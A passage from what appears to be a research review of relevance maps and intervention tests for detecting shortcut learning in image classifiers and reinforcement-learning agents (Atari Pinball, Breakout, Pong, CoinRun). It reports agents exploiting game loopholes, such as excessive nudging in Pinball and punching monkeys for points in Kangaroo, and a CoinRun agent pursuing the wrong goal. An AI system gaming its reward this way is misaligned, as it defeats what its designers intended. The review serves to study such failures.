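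A high τ means only that the model treats some images of a class very differently from the others. This may be legitimate if the class includes, for example, aeroplanes both in flight and at an airport. Missing a real shortcut seems more serious. If a model uses the same spurious cue for nearly every image of a class, the maps may form a single group and τ may be low. The earlier study contains a hint of this, since the Fisher vector classifier's use of clear sky was less apparent in the eigenvalues than in a two-dimensional plot of the maps. An agent's shortcut might go undetected for the same reason if the agent relied on the same cue in every frame.

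According to Anders and colleagues, naturally occurring cues are also hard to find because they influence a model less than backdoors do. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a pattern to training images from other classes and changing their labels. In those images, only the pattern indicates the new label, so it comes to override everything else. A source tag appears alongside a real horse, so the model also learns from the horse and relies less on the tag.

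### Pinball: a loophole

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to agents that had learned Atari games by Q-learning. Their Pinball agent first guides the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earns it an extra ball. Icons at the bottom of the screen record each pass. At this stage, the relevance lies mainly on the ball, the pipe and the icons. After the fourth pass, the relevance shifts from the icons to another pipe at the top left, where the agent scores by repeatedly sending the ball through.

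The pinball agent steers the ball by nudging the table, but not often enough to trigger the tilt penalty. The flippers, which a human player would use to keep the ball in play, receive no relevance. On a real table, a few strong nudges would end the turn.

The agent exploits a loophole rather than a spurious cue, because everything it relies on is relevant to the game. The ball's position determines what happens next, the pipes give points, and the icons count the passes. The flaw is in the simulated table, which tolerates too much nudging, so retraining the agent to ignore part of the screen would not fix it.

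Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the maps make the strategy evident from a single game, whereas an observer would have to watch many games to be sure that the agent ignores the flippers. That comparison seems fair, but counting the agent's actions might have revealed its dependence on nudging just as quickly.

### Breakout: a change of strategy

In Breakout, the maps showed an agent learning a strategy that good human players also use. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks and saved each one 200 times during training. They gave every saved network the same frames, from a game played by a fully trained agent, so that any change in relevance came from the network, not the frames.

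The ball's relative relevance rose first, and the paddle's rose a few rounds later. After about 40 of the 200 training rounds, the agents began trying to dig tunnels through the sides of the wall. A ball that passes through a tunnel bounces behind the wall and destroys many bricks without the paddle. Relevance on the tunnel area increased until about round 80 and then levelled off. The relevance of the black pixels in this area depended on the LRP rule, but the agents' play also changed, which supports the conclusion that they had learned a new strategy.

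The network's design affected what it learned. A version with one fully connected layer instead of two focused on the ball and paddle very early, but its relevance never shifted to the tunnel. It returned the ball only about three times out of four. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to tell whether a network fails to recognise the objects or recognises them but cannot use them well.

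The fully trained agent did have a serious weakness. In one game, it chased the ball to the right until its paddle was partly off the screen, then missed. Because nothing on the screen changed after that, it kept pressing right indefinitely and never launched a new ball. Relevance on the paddle fell to almost nothing once the ball was lost. In ordinary play, the agent took a random action 10% of the time, which could free it by luck and hide the weakness. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of training on nearly empty screens, and nothing suggests that a spurious cue caused it.

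They also ran SpRAy on about 95 seconds of play from each game. The Breakout maps fell into two or three groups, including one from before the agent dug the tunnel and one from when the ball was above the wall. The Pinball maps fell into three, one for the right-hand pipe and two for the left-hand pipe, with the ball high or low. So for an agent, a separate group may simply be a phase of the game. Finding a shortcut would require a further comparison, for example between similar situations where the agent bases the same action on different things.

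### Pong: a ball that earns nothing

The Atari studies used unmodified games. In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) instead designed three versions of Pong so that they would know in advance which objects should matter. The first was the ordinary game. The second added another ball that earned no reward, as a distraction. In the third, the agent gained a point for hitting the added ball and lost one for missing it.

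The researchers trained 50 agents on each version and applied LRP to 150 frames. Their attention-oriented metrics (ATOMs) use the resulting maps to rank objects by average relevance per pixel and to record which objects individual neurons respond to together. A neuron counts towards a combination, such as ball and paddle, if every object in the combination receives more than a quarter of the relevance of the neuron's top object and all other objects receive none.

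Agents trained on the first two versions gave more relevance to the original ball, though those trained on the second still gave some to the worthless ball. Agents trained on the third slightly favoured the added ball. To test whether this affected their play, the researchers set up 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents' preferences for which ball to hit matched the relevance in their maps, and those trained on the second version still sometimes went for the worthless ball.

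The choice test did not depend on LRP, so this is good evidence that the maps reflected something real about the agents' behaviour. It is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because the study did not show that the worthless ball, which was irrelevant to the reward, indicated the right action in training or helped the agents score. The agents may never have learned to ignore it, perhaps because chasing it seldom lost them a point.

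All three versions also produced neurons that responded to a ball together with the opponent's paddle. This combination is a better candidate for a shortcut, since the opponent's position can indicate where the ball is, but an intervention test is needed to determine whether it is one. During training, relevance on the agent's own paddle appeared late and coincided with a rise in the score. In Breakout, relevance similarly appeared on the paddle after it appeared on the ball.

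### CoinRun: background objects

The closest example to a true shortcut comes from CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of a level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can control how many different ones the agent trains on. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that receives a single 64 × 64 image at each step and has no memory. The agent estimates its chance of reaching the coin, discounted slightly for delay, and separately chooses an action.

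They applied integrated gradients to a layer in the middle of the network instead of to the pixels. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the layer's channels to a few features, many of which corresponded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. The resulting maps show where each feature raises or lowers the agent's estimate of success.

These maps usually let the researchers explain the agent's mistakes. In one case, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin. In another, it dropped from 94% to 85% when the agent's crouching figure resembled a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

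To check that the features did what the maps suggested, Hilton and colleagues blocked the buzzsaw feature from reaching later layers of the network. Buzzsaw collisions then ended 12.76% of 10,000 levels, up from 0.37%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed, so the feature did help the agent avoid buzzsaws. When the researchers instead left the network alone and made the buzzsaws invisible, buzzsaw collisions ended 32.20% of levels. The agent without the feature must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the maps had not identified.

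The agent in these tests had learned from an unlimited supply of levels. Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on fixed sets of levels, with two agents for each set size. Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, but those trained on small sets did much worse on new ones. The table gives averages over each pair of agents. The last column gives the share of features that two researchers judged interpretable.

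| Training levels | New levels completed | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

An agent trained on 100 levels had an estimate of success that rose smoothly as it approached the end of a level, as if it had memorised how many steps remained. The features behind this estimate focused on background objects, which have no effect on the game. In a small set of levels, a particular piece of scenery can indicate how far the agent has come, but it is a spurious cue and is no use for this in a new level.

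The evidence has two gaps. The relevance maps explain the agent's estimate of success, not its choice of action. The poor results on new levels could have other causes, such as memorised sequences of moves. Changing only the background of a familiar level would help show whether the background is responsible.

The results also suggest that relevance maps may be hardest to read when an agent has learned a shortcut, since few features were interpretable in agents trained on small training sets. The scoring method partly explains this pattern. Hilton and colleagues rated features lower if the relevance made no sense, such as when it fell on background objects, so an agent that used the background was bound to score poorly. They describe the ratings as subjective and partly unblinded.

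Even a sensible-looking relevance map can leave an agent's goal uncertain. In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the network's estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total in training, so positive relevance on the coin does not show that the agent would pursue a coin somewhere else. When the coin was elsewhere, the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues studied ran past it.

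### Can people use the maps to understand an agent?

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) tested whether people can interpret relevance maps. The study used 134 participants recruited online and three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent learned from the normal score, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one received a large penalty for being caught by a ghost.

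Half the participants saw short video clips of the agents at randomly chosen moments. The others saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that selects varied situations in which the agent's best action is worth much more than its second best. Some participants in each half also saw selective LRP maps as green highlighting on the video. Participants picked out the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

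Without maps, participants who saw the selected clips averaged 2.5 on the object task, compared with 1.5 for those who saw random clips (p = 0.008). They also chose the better agent in an average of 2.1 out of 3 comparisons, compared with 1.63 for the random-clip group (p = 0.014).

Adding maps produced no statistically significant improvement. On the object task, the average rose from 2.5 to 2.55 with selected clips and fell from 1.5 to 0.73 with random clips. The study tested only whether maps helped, but a fall of that size suggests they may have confused people. There were weaker signs of a benefit. With selected clips, the score for written descriptions of the agents' strategies rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). With random clips, the share of correct choices between agents rose from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062).

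Fewer than a third of the participants' explanations of their answers mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people thought agents with widely spread relevance were good because the agents seemed to be considering more information, but these agents had not yet learned what mattered. Others found the highlighting hard to follow in a moving video. By contrast, Greydanus and colleagues reported that their blur-based maps helped non-experts reason better about Atari agents.

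The agents in the Ms. Pac-Man study differed in their rewards, not in their reliance on a spurious cue, so the study does not directly measure how well people can spot shortcuts. It does suggest that people looking for shortcuts should choose carefully which moments to inspect. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV favours moments when the choice of action matters most, so its clips could omit a cue that affects the agent mainly in routine play.

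## How far can a relevance map be trusted?

A relevance map shows which parts of the input contributed to an output, but not what the network computed from them or what the agent would do without them. If relevance falls on the ball in Pong, the network may be using the ball's position, its speed or merely its presence. A cue can also receive a large share of the relevance without deciding the action. Suppose moving up has a value of 2, to which the ball and the opponent's paddle contribute 1 each, and removing the paddle removes only its contribution. The value of moving up then falls to 1. The agent still moves up if moving down is worth 0.5, but not if moving down is worth 1.5, and the relevance map for moving up is the same in both cases.

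### Testing what people read off agents' maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used maps to explain agents. In 11 of 90 papers, they found 46 claims that relied on a map as evidence. All 46 treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with any further experiment. In one of these, researchers placed an extra pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training. The agent carried on without eating it, as one would expect if it had memorised its route.

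Some of the claims were hard to test. One was that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what could prove this false. A narrower claim, that the agent shoots at divers as readily as at enemies, would be easy to check. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in the same form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Researchers can then change the objects and see whether the prediction holds.

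The type of change matters because blurring part of a screen produces an image the game could never display, and the network's response to such an image may mean little. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers alter the game's state and then draws a normal screen from it. They also tried to keep the concept they were testing intact. For example, moving a wall of bricks sideways preserves a tunnel through it, whereas teleporting the player can change several relevant things at once.

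They trained one agent on Breakout and one on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made three types of map. Jacobian maps use the gradient of the outputs with respect to the pixels. Perturbation maps use the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. Object maps show how much the output changes when a whole object is covered with the background colour.

The first claim was that the Breakout agent had learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them, since its maps highlighted the gap in the bricks. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it moves. But the tunnel's relevance fell when the researchers shifted the bricks left and rose when they shifted them right. Shifting the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent's response therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position. The researchers measured relevance after each change, not whether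 the agent still sent the ball through the tunnel, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a general concept of "tunnel" than against the agent aiming at tunnels.

The second claim concerned the score displayed in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent could use the score as a spurious cue to how far along a familiar route it was. The researchers tried resetting the displayed score to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score's relevance changed over time in almost the same way as in normal play. In the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in relevance was only 0.04 to 0.27.

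The maps were at least partly successful at finding shortcuts, since they highlighted the score and the agent did depend on it. But they could not show how the agent used the number or how much harm a wrong number would do. An object map measures the effect of hiding the score, which may be about the same whatever number is displayed. Some of the agent's trouble may also have come from unfamiliar screens, because the score never counts down in normal play.

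The third claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to notice nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached. In 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its relevance, with correlations for the five enemies ranging from −0.30 to 0.12. The perturbation maps showed a weak relationship in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, relevance did not change consistently in any of the three types of map.

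None of the claims held in its original form. Atrey and colleagues conclude that a saliency map is exploratory rather than explanatory, meaning that it can suggest what to test but cannot by itself establish why an agent behaves as it does. They studied only two agents and did not test LRP, but their argument applies to LRP too, because an LRP map also assigns scores to pixels and leaves people to infer the concept and the behaviour.

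### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A map can only reveal a shortcut if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

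Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible. The outline remains because the method multiplies a gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background stands out whatever the gradients are, so a viewer could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

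LRP did poorly on the weight-randomisation test in *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019). In large image classifiers, maps made with the z⁺-rule, or with the αβ-rule at its usual setting of α = 2 and β = 1, depended very little on the later layers. For one image, the z⁺-rule gave almost identical maps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

Sixt and colleagues trace the problem to the z⁺-rule's lack of negative shares, which causes each layer to mix relevance together. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 60:40 after one layer, 52:48 after two and 50.4:49.6 after three. Starting on the right gives the mirror image, so after three layers the map is nearly the same whichever output it was supposed to explain.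 The basic LRP rule avoids this because it allows negative shares. If each neuron passed 200% to the one below and −100% to the other, the difference between the two starting points would grow at every layer, though such growth can also make maps noisy.

Researchers have used the z⁺-rule on Atari agents. Those networks have far fewer layers than large image classifiers, so the problem is probably milder, but selective LRP showed a similar weakness in Huber's randomisation test. Huber and colleagues also ran the test in their benchmark of perturbation maps, using agents for four Atari games, and most methods passed. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the output layer because it counts changes in all the actions. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this.

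Huber and colleagues also uncovered a fully obscured screen in order of relevance, 84 pixels at a time. If a map is accurate, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. No method did well in every version of the test. In one version, which used random noise to obscure the screen and measured the advantage of the original action, randomly generated maps beat all five methods in two of the four games. Some methods did better after the researchers changed how they perturbed the image, so a map's apparent accuracy can depend on a fairly arbitrary choice.

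Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom developed LRP, criticise the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that the usual measure of similarity between maps favours methods that produce noise. Two unrelated noisy maps look very different, so a noisy method can pass the test without explaining anything. They also argue that maps made before and after randomisation can legitimately be similar. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no network built on them can use it, so a faithful map should show the lake as irrelevant even when the upper layers are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that results can depend on the randomisation technique.

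In Binder and colleagues' own tests, which blurred the regions that each map rated highest, LRP and guided backpropagation did substantially better than gradient maps and integrated gradients. This is good evidence that LRP finds regions that matter to a classifier, but weaker evidence that it can explain why the classifier preferred one answer to another. In an example from *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), a map that highlights a dog's fur may help explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". Similarly, a map of the regions that matter to an agent may not explain why it chose one action over another.

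### Can people find a cue they do not know about?

In the studies above, the researchers usually knew what they were looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether maps help people who don't know which cue to look for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, with a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background added to one class as the cue. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. For models counted as normal, the figure was below 10%.

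The researchers then compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the similarity for images containing the tag, where higher values mean a closer match.

| Method | Hand X-rays: model uses tag | Hand X-rays: model ignores tag | Dogs: model uses tag | Dogs: model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averages maps of noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
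| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the model did not. For the dog photographs, gradient maps from the model that ignored the tag matched the ideal map more closely than those from the model that relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

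A relevance map cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier that had learned to rely on a red patch mistook a sheep for a cow in a picture that had no patch. The researchers found the patch by tracing the mistake back to the most influential training images and mapping the pixels that mattered in those.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only some knew that it might rely on a spurious cue. Among those who did not know, the median rating for a model with a planted cue was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the model.

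Even among participants who knew about possible cues, the median with SmoothGrad was 3. It fell to 2 only with TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined in advance, so it helps only if somebody has already thought of the right concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But its approach compares explanations from models with and without the cue, and developers looking for an unknown shortcut seldom have a clean model for comparison.

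Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested LRP directly, using settings from the study that found the source tag on horse photographs. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful cue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. In test images with the watermark, its area received about twice the average relevance under all three conditions. The presence of the watermark in an image explained 45–67% of the variation in relevance, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2–3%.

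Clark and colleagues conclude that maps mainly highlight visually striking features, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes. The experiment gives strong reason not to infer a shortcut from a bright patch on a map, but it does not show that maps are independent of the network. They took absolute values, which removed the distinction between evidence for and against a class. The watermark also impaired the models that had never seen one. Their AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, fell from 0.90 without watermarks to 0.87 when half the images had them. Some of the relevance may therefore have reflected a real influence on the output, even though these models had not learned a shortcut.

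### What supports the use of maps

The best argument for LRP is that it has led people to real artefacts, including the source tag on the horse photographs and the padding around the aeroplanes, and that changing the images confirmed both. Visual salience cannot easily explain why LRP found the tag, because the neural network and the Fisher vector classifier received the same photographs, but only the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted it. Similarly, in the Breakout study, relevance on identical frames moved from one object to another during training.

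These successes show that relevance maps can reveal shortcuts, but not how often they do. Researchers are more likely to publish a map that reveals a surprising artefact than one that doesn't, and nobody knows how many shortcuts the same methods have missed.

Looking at many maps together is more reliable than looking at one. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people tend to generalize from explanations of individual inputs. If a map highlights a watermark, they assume that the model relies on it wherever it appears. SpRAy helps check such assumptions by showing how many maps share a pattern, as it did with the padding, but it is less suited to cues that move. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead adds up relevance within meaningful regions of each image, such as objects, and reports finding shortcuts that affected only a small fraction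 of images. Both approaches still require an intervention test, because a feature can attract relevance in thousands of images merely by being conspicuous.

### False alarms and missed shortcuts

A false alarm occurs when a map highlights a cue that the model does not use as a shortcut. Visual salience can cause this, and so can a feature that helps the model interpret another feature. Suppose that one pixel's brightness is the sum of the brightness of a dog's fur and a watermark, and that a second pixel contains only the watermark. The model can recover the fur's brightness by subtracting the second pixel from the first. The watermark then receives relevance even if it is equally common on cats and dogs, and a model that ignored it would be less accurate.

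Unstable relevance can also cause false alarms. To address this, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, randomly switch off some of a network's neurons, make an LRP map, and repeat this many times. In a photograph that the network classified as a castle, ordinary LRP also highlighted a lamppost, but the lamppost's relevance was negative in some of the repetitions. Keeping only the pixels with positive relevance in 95% of the maps removes such unstable highlights. It cannot remove a conspicuous watermark that receives relevance every time, and it might hide a cue that the model uses only weakly.

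If developers follow up a false alarm with an intervention test, they lose little more than the time the test takes. In a simulated game, the test may mean moving one object and running the agent again, though for medical images it could require new data. Skipping the test and training the model to ignore the highlighted feature is riskier, because it may remove information the model needs.

A missed shortcut usually does more harm than a false alarm because it may stay hidden until conditions change. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test data often share the training data's spurious correlations. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained with the informative watermark had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar images, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. In a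 second experiment, where overall brightness helped to distinguish animals from vehicles, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 once brightness was no longer informative. Developers who can run intervention tests with little effort should therefore accept a fair number of false alarms, and also test some plausible cues that the maps do not highlight.

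## What happens when the suspected cue is changed or removed?

Atari Pong agents with excellent scores did no better than random play when researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, which showed that the agents depended on the paddle's position.

### Pong: following the opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and lies between −21 and 21. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded both heights every 10 frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore place its own paddle well by looking at the opponent's. The researchers suggest that the opponent's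 paddle may be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

Relevance maps of ordinary agents, which play from pixels, highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looked sensible because a human player would watch the same three objects.

The problem became visible in a different kind of agent, Delfosse and colleagues' Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent (SCoBot), which bases its decisions on quantities that people can name. An object extractor first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed functions then calculate relations between the objects, such as vertical distance. A small neural network learns by reinforcement to choose actions from these numbers, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steered right because the left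 flag was more than 15 pixels away in that direction.

In the Pong state the researchers examined, the tree selected its move using the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The researchers looked closely at the opponent's movements only after finding this, and they noticed that the opponent followed the ball.

The tree explained the SCoBot's decisions but not those of the pixel-based agents. To test both kinds of agent, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, so the ball behaved as before. Both kinds had been trained on ordinary Pong, and their performance fell to about the level of random play.

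Delfosse and colleagues argue that this result casts doubt on the faithfulness of the maps. That seems too strong, because the maps highlighted the opponent's paddle and the agents depended on it. But the maps did not show what the agents used it for. A viewer could easily assume that the agents were aiming shots past the opponent, when they were using its paddle to locate the ball.

### Repairing the agent by deleting an input

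Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBot by training it with the opponent removed from its list of objects. The repaired agents could play when the opponent was invisible, and in ordinary Pong they averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots that received the full list.

The second result had to follow from the first, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position gets the same input whether or not the paddle is visible. The informative finding is that an agent can play ordinary Pong well without seeing its opponent, apparently by hitting steep shots that are hard to return.

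This repair deletes the opponent's position from the input rather than penalising its relevance. Deletion guarantees that the agent cannot use the position, whereas a penalty only discourages the agent from using it. But deletion also prevents legitimate uses, such as aiming away from the opponent, and it is easy only when the opponent is a separate item in the input. For a pixel-based agent, someone would have to erase the opponent's paddle from every frame.

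The researchers also tried an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, because points are rare early in training. An agent playing at random took about 2,230 steps to win one, and about 820 with the extra reward. The researchers report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. The extra reward leaves the opponent in the input but makes the ball more useful to follow.

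SCoBots, which are more transparent than pixel-based agents, did at least about as well as them in nine Atari games. However, their object extractor read almost perfect positions from the game's memory. When the researchers simulated an extractor that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, versions that kept the neural network still learned comparably well in every game except Kangaroo.

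### HackAtari: making the game easier

An agent may score lower in an altered game because the new game is harder, so a lower score does not prove that the agent relied on a shortcut. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore tested agents mainly on simplified games. An agent that has learned the task properly should do at least as well on an easier version, so difficulty cannot explain a drop in its score.

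The tool HackAtari offers more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. In one version of Pong, it freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The opponent looks the same, but its position no longer tracks the approaching ball.

Every type of agent trained on the ordinary games did worse overall when tested, without further training, on about 30 variations of 17 games. IMPALA, an algorithm that trains on many copies of a game at once, was the most robust of the pixel-based methods, but its performance still fell by more than 50% in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. SCoBots' performance fell by less than 30% in nine of those 15 games. SCoBots also had the smallest average drop across games, at 20%.

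To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues ran an online study with one variation for each of the 15 games. Of the 160 people who completed it, 128 remained in the final data, although the paper gives 134 elsewhere. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. They did better on the altered version in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

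People had some advantages over the agents in the study. They always played the altered game last, after more practice, and could keep learning while they played it. A sample instruction screen also described the change in advance ("All cars are stopped"). The agents received no description and could not learn during the test. The comparison supports the claim that most of the altered games are not harder for people, but it is less convincing evidence of how well people and agents adapt.

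The way the researchers calculated changes in performance also matters. They first subtracted the score of a random player:

change = [(altered score − random score) − (original score − random score)] / |original score − random score|

Here each score is compared with a random player's score in the same version of the game. In Pong, a random player scores about −20.6 in both versions. People averaged −15.2 in the original and −12.2 in the version with the frozen opponent. This 3-point gain counts as a 55% improvement because they started only 5.4 points above random. IMPALA dropped from 9 to 6, which counts as a loss of only 10% because it started so much higher. People who play badly have little room to get worse and a lot of room to improve, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentage.

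### Could an unfamiliar screen explain the drop?

A network may respond poorly to an easier version of a game because the screen is unlike those it trained on, even if it never relied on a spurious cue. The table compares two pixel-based agents with people. PPO is a widely used algorithm that trains a policy directly.

| Change to the game | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
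| Boxing: player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields are 3 pixels to the right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Freeway: all cars are stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: monkeys and coconuts are gone | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

The Boxing result supports the objection. When one boxer's colour was changed, both agents' scores fell from near perfect to slightly below zero, although the rules and the best strategy stayed the same. The agents probably no longer recognised their own boxer. This failure is different from following an opponent instead of a ball, although the old colour could also be called a spurious cue. Agents that receive a list of objects are barely affected by colour changes, because the extractor identifies the boxer whatever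 its colour. Part of the SCoBots' advantage may therefore come from their object extractor rather than a better strategy.

Unfamiliar colours do not always cause a collapse, and their effect can depend on which objects change, not just on how unusual the screen looks. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks in Breakout red, PPO scored 413, slightly more than its original 391. Its score collapsed only when the paddle and ball changed colour.

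Freezing the opponent in Pong gives better evidence of a shortcut, because every object looks the same and only the relationship between the opponent's paddle and the ball changes. PPO's score fell by 33 points. The scores of four other pixel-based agents, all of which estimate future reward, fell by between 18 and 37 points. These four had trained for 200 million frames, ten times as many as in Delfosse and colleagues' experiments, so longer training had not removed the problem.

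Reliance on the opponent is the most likely reason for the larger losses. The altered game still presents an unusual combination, with the ball approaching while the opponent stands far from the ball's line, but this combination alone doesn't defeat every agent. Without training on the altered game, IMPALA lost only 3 points, and another PPO agent, which saw the objects on a blank background, fell only from 18 to 12. These results also show that agents trained on the same game can differ in how much they depend on the same cue.

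Other drops have different explanations. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues observed that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points. Removing the monkeys closes this loophole and takes away the agents' source of reward. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, an agent that has learned to wait for cars to pass might wait forever behind one that has stopped. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts. Their results show that many agents cope badly with small changes, but simplifying a game rules out only added difficulty as the cause of a drop.

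### CoinRun: moving the coin

Moving an object can be a cleaner test than hiding or recolouring it, because nothing on the screen looks new. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun from its usual place beside the end wall to random places that the agent could reach. They counted the levels in which the agent ran past the coin to the end separately from those in which it died or got stuck.

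An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the test needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often their agent would have touched an invisible coin. The agent missed real coins slightly less often than this baseline predicted. In *CoinRun* (2023), a separate study of the same problem, the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that this small advantage may have come just from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from having partly learned the right goal.

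Langosco and colleagues next tested whether, instead of pursuing the coin, the agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going, so its policy was to move right.

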